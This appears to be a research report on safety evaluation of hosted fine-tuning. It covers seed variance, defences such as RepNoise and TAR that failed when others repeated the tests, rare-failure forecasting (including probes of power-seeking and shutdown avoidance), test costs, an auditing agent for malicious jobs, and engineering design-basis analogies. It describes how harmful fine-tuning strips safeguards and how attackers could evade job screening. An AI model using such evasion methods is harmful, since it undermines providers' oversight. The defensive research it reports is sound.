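Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can produce models that differ in safety. Kathleen Fraser's team at Canada's National Research Council measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on the Dolly dataset and on an equally large part of Alpaca. They ran each pairing of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. A further experiment, described below, brought the total to 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's harm score was the share of 440 harmful requests it fulfilled.

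Fine-tuning raised the average harm score well above the original model's in every pairing, but the exact size of the rise was less certain. After four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, the widest gap in the study. Part of that gap came from chance, because the model's answers varied each time it was asked, but the seed probably made a real difference too. With 440 requests, chance gives a standard error of at most about 0.02 at these scores, and five identical models would usually score within 0.05 of each other.

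Some published results are small enough for the choice of seed to matter. Zloczower and colleagues used a single seed for each of their 72 attacks on defended models. The average rise in harm was far too large to be seed noise, but the smallest rise, 0.022, could easily have been a fall with another seed. This comparison is approximate because the two teams measured harm differently.

Asking the same model again also changed its score, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one case, a model refused to insult Asian students and criticised the user for asking, then wrote a racist attack on them when it received the same request again, so a provider that collects one answer per request could see either response.

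A further experiment tested whether the damage comes from the data's content or from the training process. The team kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers, and trained the model on those. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. After one pass over its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before training. Training itself therefore does little harm if the data resembles what the model already writes.

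If a provider tests with artificial datasets in place of customers' private ones and uses the base model to write the answers, the test will probably make the service look safer than it is.

The team also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service. Five copies trained on Alpaca with different seeds were safer on average than the original model, perhaps because OpenAI had added safeguards, but their scores varied widely. A Dolly job cost $37.95 and an Alpaca job $17.42, so the team repeated only the cheaper one. Cost is also why many studies run each setting only once.

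### Defences that failed when others repeated the test

Random seeds can determine whether a defence appears to work at all. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) attacked the open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat at three learning rates, with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The model's harm score rose to between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defence, but stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 with their RepNoise defence.

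Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks with the same model, code, data and settings. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

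They found the same problem with TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) had described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its tests. TAR was meant to stop attackers from restoring a model's dangerous biological knowledge, which was measured with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. For three of the attacks, the original study reported scores from about 25% to about 45%. When each attack was run with five seeds, its best run scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

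Other small changes had similar effects:

- Standard training software made the attacks more reliable than the custom software in the original studies.
- An early version of TAR seemed to have lost its biological knowledge when asked in the benchmark's official format. When Qi, Wei and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right.
- Training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its harmful behaviour, so the defence had probably hidden the information without removing it.

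These experiments gave the attacker the weights, so repeating a failed run was easier than on a hosted service. A hosted provider still has to use enough seeds in its own test. If an attack works with one seed in five, a single run misses it 80% of the time and five runs miss it 33% of the time. The provider needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

The performance of more recent defences also depends on the test set-up. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a defence called BECON and tested it on Llama-2-7B. The protected model gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five passes over harmful data, 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50 passes. They say the defence slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it, which fits these results. If they had stopped testing at five passes, the defence would have looked much more effective.

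In another experiment, closer to a hosted service, the researchers mixed harmful examples into 1,000 maths problems and averaged the results over three seeds. With 5% harmful data, an older defence called Booster did slightly better than BECON (1.76% harmful answers against 2.00%). With 25%, Booster did much worse (13.49% against 7.06%), so a provider that tested only one mixture could have chosen the wrong defence.

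### Why the highest score is usually too high

A search can miss the most harmful job, which makes the reported worst case too low. Noise has the opposite effect, because the run with the highest measured score is likely to be one that noise raised above its true score.

Suppose a provider tests 100 combinations of settings that are all equally harmful, with a true score of 0.50, and its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will average about 0.575, or about 0.597 with 1,000 combinations, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate. The overestimate is smaller when one combination is clearly worse than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest. The provider also can't assume that the overestimate will cancel out the harm that the search missed, because the two are unrelated.

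The provider can avoid this problem by finding the worst job with one set of measurements and reporting its score from another. It can hold back some of its harmful requests during the search, then test only the highest-scoring models on them. If the top model's score drops from 0.58 to 0.50 on the new requests, luck probably inflated the first score.

The provider should also train the leading jobs again with new seeds to see how often an attacker would get an especially harmful model. If one seed happens to produce such a model, new test requests will confirm that it is harmful, and an attacker who made it could use it. But a job that reaches 0.80 with every seed is more dangerous than one that reaches 0.80 once and 0.40 nine times, particularly on a service that might close the attacker's account after a few attempts.

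Several jobs may finish so close together that the provider can't tell which is worst. Bergstra and Bengio suggest a way to handle this. For each trial *s*, they estimate the probability *w_s* that it is really the best, by simulating many sets of scores with the same amount of noise and counting how often each trial wins. If *μ_s* is the trial's score on fresh data, their estimate for the best trial is

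Σ *w_s μ_s*, added up over all the trials.

Suppose two jobs score 0.62 and 0.60 in the search, each with a standard error of 0.03. The first then has a 0.68 probability of being the worse job. If they score 0.55 and 0.59 on new requests, the estimate for the worse job is 0.68 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 0.59, or about 0.56. Reporting 0.62 would overstate the harm. A cautious provider might still report 0.59 as well, because missing a dangerous job is usually worse than overrating the danger of a safe one.

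### Can a provider forecast the rare cases?

A clean sample shows only whether each job passed. Two models can both pass even if one gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

They worked with prompts instead of training jobs. For each prompt, they estimated *p*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). If *ψ_n* is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

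ln(1/*n*) = *aψ_n* + *b*.

The team fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a sample, then extended the line to larger values of *n*.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1%. Between those two points, −ln *p* shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line continues, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in *n*. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a *p* of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

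Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of failure on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a provider that had seen no failures would otherwise have little basis for an estimate.

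Another of their experiments comes closer to customers' models. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

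The method could plausibly work for honest customers' fine-tuning jobs. Each fine-tuned model would take the place of a prompt, and *p* would be its rate of harmful answers. The provider would test perhaps 1,000 models, fit the line to the ten worst and forecast the worst of 100,000. It would need many answers from each of those ten. If a model gave 440 answers and none were harmful, the provider would know only that *p* is probably below 0.7%, so it could not place the model on the line.

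No published study appears to have tried this with training jobs, and the errors would probably be larger than with prompts. Several of the ten worst models could come from one customer. A small change in settings can also cause a jump like the one with RepNoise, which a straight line fitted to milder jobs would not predict. A provider with 20,000 finished models could check the method by forecasting the worst of them from a sample of 1,000 and then testing the rest.

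The method has a more basic problem with malicious jobs, which are a separate group with a different purpose, not the extreme end of ordinary customer training. If 0.1% of jobs are malicious, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the provider would then fit its line entirely to honest jobs. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They suggest combining forecasts with a deliberate search for failures, because the two make different mistakes. A search can find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place.

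## What do the tests cost, and can checking every job replace them?

Expert time is the main cost of a worst-case test. At list prices, training and evaluating the models for a 40-trial search costs about $4,000, while a small expert team costs hundreds of thousands of dollars over six weeks. A provider that checks every customer's job as it arrives can skip much of its typical-job sampling, but it still needs the worst-case test because even a strong check misses many malicious jobs.

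### A cost formula and a worked example

One test costs

*n*(*T* + *E*) + *X*,

where *n* is the number of runs, *T* is the cost of training one model, *E* is the cost of evaluating it and *X* is the cost of expert time. The provider pays this again for each new base model, and for each change of limits that could alter the result.

Providers usually charge for supervised training by the token, counting the whole dataset once for each pass. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-4.1 at $25 per million training tokens and GPT-4.1 mini at $5. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at $0.01. That must be per thousand tokens, or $10 per million, because the same page lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.003, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* lists that model at $3 per million. OpenAI charged for reinforcement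 training by time, and its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists o4-mini at $100 an hour.

Fine-tuning jobs vary widely in size. At GPT-4.1's price, the 1,700-token sample job in OpenAI's guide would cost about four cents. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports an average of $120 per job, which would buy 4.8 million training tokens at the same price. The worked example uses a job between these two sizes.

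| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a supervised job | 2,000 examples of 500 tokens, three passes: 3 million training tokens | Assumption |
| Training price | $25 per million tokens, so *T* = $75 | Published, GPT-4.1 |
| Safety test | 2,000 answers, with 200 tokens in each request and 500 in each answer | Assumption |
| Price of running the tuned model | $3 per million tokens in, $12 out: $13.20 per test | Published, GPT-4.1 |
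| Scoring by another model | Reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each answer | Assumption |
| Price of the scoring model | $2 per million tokens in, $10 out: $6 per test | Published, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Competence test, for worst-case runs | 560 questions, 300 tokens in and 500 out: $3.86 | Length assumed, GPT-4.1 prices published |
| Expert time | $10,000 per person per week, including overheads | Assumption |

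*E* is therefore $19.20 for a typical job and about $23 for a worst-case run, which also needs the competence test.

The cost estimate for the expert team requires further assumptions. Four people work for six weeks and do 20 reinforcement fine-tuning runs of 24 hours each, at OpenAI's price of $100 an hour. They test each model on ten long simulated network attacks at $85 each, which is AISI's estimate for a closed model. The hourly price is recent but not current, because it applied to o4-mini and OpenAI's shutdown date for that model has passed.

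| Test | Runs | Training | Evaluation | Expert time (assumed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample, using customers' finished models | 300 | $0 | $5,760 | 2 person-weeks, $20,000 | About $26,000 |
| Typical sample, retrained on a new base model | 300 | $22,500 | $5,760 | 2 person-weeks, $20,000 | About $48,000 |
| Worst-case search of the settings, one dataset | 40 | $3,000 | $923 | 4 person-weeks, $40,000 | About $44,000 |
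| Expert team for six weeks | 20 | $48,000 | $17,000 | 24 person-weeks, $240,000 | About $305,000 |

Expert time makes up about 90% of the cost of the 40-trial search and almost 80% of the cost of the expert test. A provider that has already paid the experts should therefore do extra runs. Repeating the search on seven more datasets would add about $27,000 in computing, and training the three worst jobs again with 14 new seeds each would add about $4,000.

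The totals are only a rough guide. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the computing for the retrained sample would cost about $15,000 instead of $28,000, even though Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the normal rate for running tuned versions of its newer models. A provider also pays its own costs rather than list prices. Microsoft has offered a developer tier that halves the price of training, which suggests that list prices can be well above cost. But providers don't bill customers for all the time a job takes. In OpenAI's worked example, the customer pays for four hours of a six-hour reinforcement job. The unbilled time includes 20 minutes of safety checks on the data and 30 minutes of safety tests on the finished model.

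Expert pay is the least certain input, and the example leaves out the cost of commissioning specialist data. Even so, $305,000 is well below the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, so a testing team with this budget could miss something that attacker would find.

Attacks can be far cheaper than tests. The harmful training that Stanford HAI described cost $0.20, and a tester could repeat it for about the same price. But the provider also has to look for unpublished attacks and decide when it has looked hard enough, while an attacker needs only one job that works.

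### How often the provider has to pay

A test result is useful only while the provider still offers the base model. OpenAI, for example, will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

Services also change between model releases. Microsoft (2026) announced three updates to reinforcement training in April alone. One let customers train o4-mini from more than 13 regions, which should not affect how harmful a tuned model can be. Another added three models that customers can use to score answers during training. This widened the range of training jobs customers can run, which was a reason to repeat at least part of a worst-case test. The third was a guide to good practice, which could change typical jobs without changing the worst case.

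Suppose a provider releases two base models for tuning in a year and changes its limits three times. Hiring the expert team all five times would cost about $1.5 million. The provider could instead hire the team only for the two new models, for $610,000, and rerun the team's saved attacks after each change to the limits. At the prices above, rerunning a supervised attack costs about $100, and rerunning a 24-hour reinforcement attack costs about $3,250. The reruns would show whether old attacks had become more effective, but would not find new attacks that the changes had made possible.

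### Risks, delays and customer data

A successful worst-case test produces a dangerous model, which the provider then has to protect. On a service that uses LoRA, the newly trained weights may be a small file that is easy to copy. If the base model is closed, that file is of little use without the base model's weights. The dataset and training settings may be more sensitive, because any customer who had them could submit the same job and, if it passed screening, receive a similar model.

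The provider can reduce this risk by keeping the test models on an isolated network, restricting who can send them requests, and deleting the weights after scoring. It would still need to store the data, settings and seed securely to repeat the result. It could also stop training once a model crosses the danger threshold. It would then know that the service needs more safeguards, but not how much more dangerous the model could have become. Typical-job testing adds much less risk of this kind, because the customers' models already exist.

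Privacy is a bigger problem for typical-job testing than for worst-case testing, which needs no customer data. Microsoft promises to protect what customers send to its models, and what the models return, the same way it protects their documents and email. It runs its safety checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service, and stores no training data in connection with them. Automated scoring of finished models could probably work within such rules, but rerunning customers' training jobs would be harder to do under them.

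Testing can also delay a launch. If each run takes six hours, as in OpenAI's example, a guided search that does its 40 runs one after another takes ten days. An expert test takes weeks, but it doesn't have to delay the release of the base model. Google opened training of Gemini 3.8 Flash eleven weeks after releasing the model, which would be long enough for the six-week test in the example.

### Honest customers who fail the checks

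Checks can block harmless jobs, and customers may be unable to find out why. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data analysis into lists of steps. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The user then retrained on an older dataset that had passed before, with the same seed and settings, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem, and advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting a rejected job.

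This is one user's report, and the thread gives no technical cause. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's training or its safety test probably changed between the two runs. Either way, a provider should keep a set of harmless jobs and rerun it whenever it changes a check, to find such failures before customers do.

In another user report, *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. The same file had caused no trouble on GPT-3.5. The clean moderation result is weak evidence that the file was harmless, though the user treated it as evidence. Egler and colleagues ran the same tool on eight malicious datasets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. But it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, including a passage about why people fear death.

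### Checking each job as it arrives

A provider that tests every finished model doesn't need to estimate the share of bad ones from a sample. Microsoft already scans every training file and tests every finished model for four kinds of harmful content, including violence and self-harm. It tests customers' models the same way it tests its base models.

For those four categories, this amounts to a typical-job test with no sampling error. But the check doesn't measure other problems, such as help with computer intrusion or the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training.

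Adding more tests to every check soon becomes expensive. At $19.20 a model, the safety test in the worked example would cost $1.92 million for 100,000 jobs, compared with $5,760 for a sample of 300. A sensible compromise is to give every model a short check and a random sample a much longer one. The sample would also show how often the short check passes a model it should have blocked.

### An AI agent that investigates each job

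A fixed set of questions can miss a model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances. Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent, an AI system that chooses what to examine. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, request a summary of the whole dataset, and question the model before and after training. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to anything suspicious in the data, and write its own code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

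The team trained eight malicious and five harmless models through OpenAI's service and ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. With all the tools and the alarm set at a score of 9, the agent raised the alarm in 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones.

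| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The standard benchmark only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to the models | 20.3% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The 1% figure is fragile because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. When the team raised the alarm threshold enough to avoid it, the agent caught only 6.2% of the malicious jobs. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence, but these audits weren't independent, since they covered only five models. The team also deliberately included difficult harmless cases, such as training in Kashmiri, a language with little data, so ordinary customer jobs might cause fewer false alarms.

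Harmless training that slightly weakened a model's refusals remained hard to classify. The agent often gave such models high scores, sometimes with good reason. The Kashmiri model, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. A capable auditor may also get harmful answers from a model whose training did no damage. The study counted an alarm on any of the five harmless jobs as an error, but a provider might want to know about a weakened model regardless of the customer's intent. The provider could offer a careless customer better settings or extra safety data, and close accounts only when there is evidence of malice.

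Cost is another obstacle. An audit using only the training data and questions to the models took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average price of training. It caught 20.3% of malicious jobs. Audits with the full set of tools cost more. When a second agent reviewed ten of the cheaper audits per job and investigated further, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms. Ten audits per job would cost at least $10, or $1 million for 100,000 jobs.

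Newer AI models may make better auditors. The choice of model affects detection, which fell from 20.3% to 16.6% when the team replaced Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o3 in the cheaper version. But a more capable model is not always usable. The team avoided Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material.

Egler and colleagues expected that access to a model's internal activity would improve detection. *CANARY* (2026) proposes such a check, which looks for traces of harmful training in the model's internal states. The check could be much cheaper than an audit because the model only processes a set of prompts twice and writes no answers. It might also catch jobs with only 1% to 5% harmful data, where the model's ordinary answers can look safe.

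### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in practice

Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs a year, of which 100 are malicious, and the auditing agent performs as well as it did in the study.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Honest jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only about 5% of the 1,055 flagged jobs are malicious. If the provider blocked every flagged job, it would turn away about 18 honest jobs for each malicious one. If a person spent half an hour on each flagged job instead, the reviews would take about 13 working weeks a year. A large provider could afford that, but the reviewer would need permission to read customers' data and enough skill to recognise an attack that automated moderation had missed.

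The ratio of caught attacks to false alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are and on the false-alarm rate. If ten jobs were malicious instead of 100, the agent would catch five or six and still flag about 1,000 honest ones. It would flag about 4,700 honest jobs if 100 were malicious and the false-alarm rate were 4.7%.

The provider also has to decide what to do after an alarm. If it only rejects the job, the attacker can try again. An attacker who submits five jobs, each with an independent 56.2% chance of rejection, has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Microsoft doesn't charge for rejected jobs, and its rejections name the harm categories. This is fair to honest customers, but it would also give an attacker free attempts and some feedback unless repeated failures led to closer review or a closed account.

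### Why the checks need a worst-case test

The 56.2% is an equally weighted average over eight attacks, but an attacker can choose the one the agent is worst at catching. The agent caught every attack at least once, but its success varied widely, and it did worst when the training data held no obvious sign of harm. If all 100 malicious customers in the table used the attack it is worst at catching, it would catch far fewer of them.

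Attackers can also design jobs to evade the check. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The provider therefore needs skilled people to attack the check, and to attack it again when the provider changes the underlying AI model, since the new model may miss things the old one caught.

Testing the check doesn't show how much harm the missed jobs could do. In the example, 44 malicious customers get the models they wanted. A worst-case test with screening off shows whether those models could be dangerously capable or would only refuse less. If they could be dangerous, the provider would not know which customers had them.

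## How do other safety-critical fields choose what to test against?

Engineers can't test a wing, a reactor or a dam against everything that might happen to it, so each field has agreed on a severe case that the design must survive, and often on a margin beyond it. Events worse than the chosen case sometimes occur. Software engineers can test a program the way people normally use it or look for ways to make it fail, which is closer to the choice providers face when testing fine-tuning.

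### Aircraft: the highest expected load, times 1.5

US rules for airliners start from the limit load, the highest load expected in service. *Factor of safety*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, multiplies this by 1.5 to give the ultimate load. Under the Code's *Strength and deformation* (2010), the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer must show this for every critical loading condition, and can rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable.

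On 28 March 2010, Boeing loaded a 787 airframe to 150% of the most extreme forces it expected the aircraft ever to meet. It had already tested the same airframe at 100% of those forces, known as the limit load. In the 150% test, the wings bent upward by about 25 feet (7.6 metres), and the engineers also raised the fuselage pressure to 150% of its normal maximum. Ten days later, after reviewing thousands of measurements, Boeing (2010) announced that the aircraft had met every requirement. Boeing says more than 100,000 smaller tests supported the full-scale ones.

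A pass shows that a wing is strong enough, but not how much load would break it. Airbus learned the breaking load of the A380's wing when it broke between the two engines in a test, at 1.45 times the limit load. That was 3.3% short of the target, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service*.

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the 1.5 factor of safety for aircraft to the US Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. The nominal factor in the early 1920s was 2.0, but aircraft whose designs implied a factor of 1.5 were flying safely, so 1.5 became the standard. Nobody derived it from an acceptable rate of accidents. Various spacecraft have used 1.4.

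The margin is meant to cover only loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. Zipay and colleagues stress that it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials, or manufacturing faults.

Loads above the limit do occur. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence far more severe than its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board experienced up to 5 g. The usual limit for an airliner's manoeuvres is 2.5 g, which makes the ultimate load 3.75 g. The 747 survived, although the rules don't guarantee that an aircraft will withstand more than its ultimate load.

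A provider of fine-tuning could use the same method for anything it caps. If its service allows at most 1,000 training updates per job, it could run its attacks to 1,500 and require the model to stay below the danger threshold throughout. This would leave a margin for attackers who train a little more efficiently than the testers did. It would not protect against a dataset the testers never thought of, just as the factor of 1.5 doesn't protect against a mistake in the analysis. Multiplying the harm score makes less sense, because a 70% rate of compliance with harmful requests would become an impossible 105%.

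### Nuclear accidents: a fixed list, then probabilities

Nuclear plant designers work from a list of design-basis accidents, which the plant must survive without a dangerous release of radiation. The best-known is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system. Under US rules, the emergency cooling must then keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (1,204°C), even if one safety component fails at the same time. The traditional safety margin comes from pessimistic assumptions, such as that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate.

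This approach works if a plant that survives the listed accidents will also survive all the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave reasons to doubt that. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break did. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

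The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Analysts using this method list the events that could start an accident and work out what happens if each safety system works or fails. If event *i* occurs *f_i* times a year, and the safety systems then fail to protect the core with probability *p_i*, the yearly frequency of core damage is

Σ *f_i p_i*, added up over all the starting events.

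Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails 2% of the time. If the generators fail independently, the plant will lose all power about once in 50,000 years (0.05 × 0.02²). Now suppose that one in 200 losses of outside power comes from a flood that also ruins both generators. The plant will then lose all power about once in 3,700 years. The flood is rare, but it accounts for over 90% of the risk because it disables both generators.

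On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for about 6 metres. Only one generator kept working, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, but had not built defences against one that high.

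A design basis that sets only a pass mark doesn't show how quickly things get worse beyond it. At Fukushima, protection failed abruptly once the water rose above the ground on which the reactors stood. Nuclear engineers call this kind of abrupt failure a cliff edge. After the accident, European regulators had plants examine how far conditions could exceed the design basis before reaching a cliff edge. The US regulator required plants to keep portable equipment, such as pumps and generators, for emergencies beyond the design basis.

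Fine-tuning also has cliff edges. The RepNoise defence, for example, failed suddenly when the learning rate doubled. The closest equivalent to a portable pump is a measure that works whichever attack succeeded, such as being able to switch off a tuned model within minutes.

Two checks can also fail for the same reason. If each missed 44% of malicious jobs independently, together they would miss about 19%. But if both relied on the same AI model, or looked for the same few kinds of harm, they could miss mostly the same jobs, and together miss nearly 44%.

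### Nuclear security: an attacker of stated means

US nuclear plants must also withstand deliberate attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* explains that a design-basis threat describes the attributes of the adversaries a plant must defend against "with high assurance". The design-basis threat has been part of US regulations since 1979.

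The current text is in *Purpose and scope*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations. It describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to target. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. They also have help from an insider, who either takes an active part, such as disabling alarms, or only supplies information. The plant must separately prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat, and a cyber attack. A nearly identical list covers the theft of nuclear material.

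The threat that nuclear plants must plan for is frightening but limited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) revised the rule to cover attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. Under another US rule, plants need not be designed to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, which leaves that defence to the government. The requirements also depend on the site. For example, operators of some spent fuel stores don't have to plan for a bomb on a boat. The published text doesn't give the number of attackers or the weight of explosives, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the standard is.

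The threat a field chooses to test against can also go out of date. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the standard threat in the 1990s was one team of three attackers with a single passive insider. This had barely changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that the authorities would detect any larger conspiracy, but nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

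When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with stated skills and a rough budget. This was a design-basis threat, although OpenAI didn't call it one. A provider of hosted fine-tuning would also limit how many accounts and attempts the attacker is assumed to have.

A provider could also assume a passive insider, as the regulation does, and tell its testers which categories its data check covers and where the thresholds are. A former employee might reveal the same details. If the service stays safe only while they are secret, the provider should know that before somebody leaks them.

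### Dams: from a maximum to a probability

For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people, to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation". NOAA, the US weather agency, has defined this as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. Engineers use that depth and the condition of the land upstream to calculate the flood, which they call the "probable maximum flood".

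The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how engineers estimate the maximum. They start with a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which of these could have happened over the dam. They then scale up the rain from each storm as if the air had held as much water as it ever does there:

adjusted rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum water in the air ÷ water in the air during the storm).

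For example, if a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air that held 50 mm of water, and the air at that place can hold 65 mm, the adjusted figure is 650 mm. A further correction allows for mountains.

Each step depends heavily on judgement. In July 1942, a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours. The area had no conventional rain gauges, and the record figure came from a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States now depend on how far from Smethport engineers think the same storm could have occurred. The National Academies committee also found little support for the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to the water in the air, though it accepted the adjustment based on that assumption as a plausible safety factor.

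The committee's most basic objection was to the idea of a maximum, because it found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and some storms have exceeded the official estimates. It therefore proposed redefining the maximum as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a stated period of climate. The existing estimates correspond very roughly to probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, so two dams that both met the old standard could differ a thousandfold in risk.

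The committee didn't choose the new probability, because that choice depends on how much risk society will accept. But it showed why 1 in 10,000 might be too high. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so at that probability about two would face catastrophic failure each year.

Such probabilities are hard to estimate from records that cover about 10 to 100 years. NOAA's published rainfall tables stop at the 1-in-1,000-year storm, according to a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee wants to use detailed climate simulations instead, and expects them to be good enough within a decade. The old standard has worked well despite its weak foundations, according to the National Academies.

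Worst-case fine-tuning tests resemble the old method more than their name suggests. Testers usually start with attacks that worked on other models, try them on their own model, and search for settings that make them stronger. Like the catalogue of storms, the catalogue of attacks is incomplete, and no one knows what is missing.

The new definition suits honest customers better. A provider could find the harm score that only one honest job in 10,000 would exceed. But like the dam committee, it would have to multiply that rate by the number of jobs. With 100,000 jobs a year, about ten customers would receive a model with a higher score.

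### Software: testing normal use or looking for failures

Software engineers have compared the two approaches directly. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended that developers create an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a program, and put most of their effort into the functions that people use most. In operational testing, the tester picks inputs at random according to this profile. The alternative, debug testing, is to pick inputs that seem likely to make the program fail.

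Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked which method leaves the program more reliable once the developers have fixed every failure they found. Suppose a program has one fault. (The study avoids this word because programmers can disagree about what counts as a single fault, but it will do here.) Let *q* be the chance that a random use triggers the fault and *d* the chance that one debug test does. After *T* tests, the expected chance of failure per use is

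- *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ with operational testing;
- *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ with debug testing.

Debug testing is better if *d* is larger than *q*, meaning the testers are better at triggering the fault than ordinary users are. But if a debug test costs ten times as much as an operational one, it has to be about ten times as likely to trigger the fault to be the better choice.

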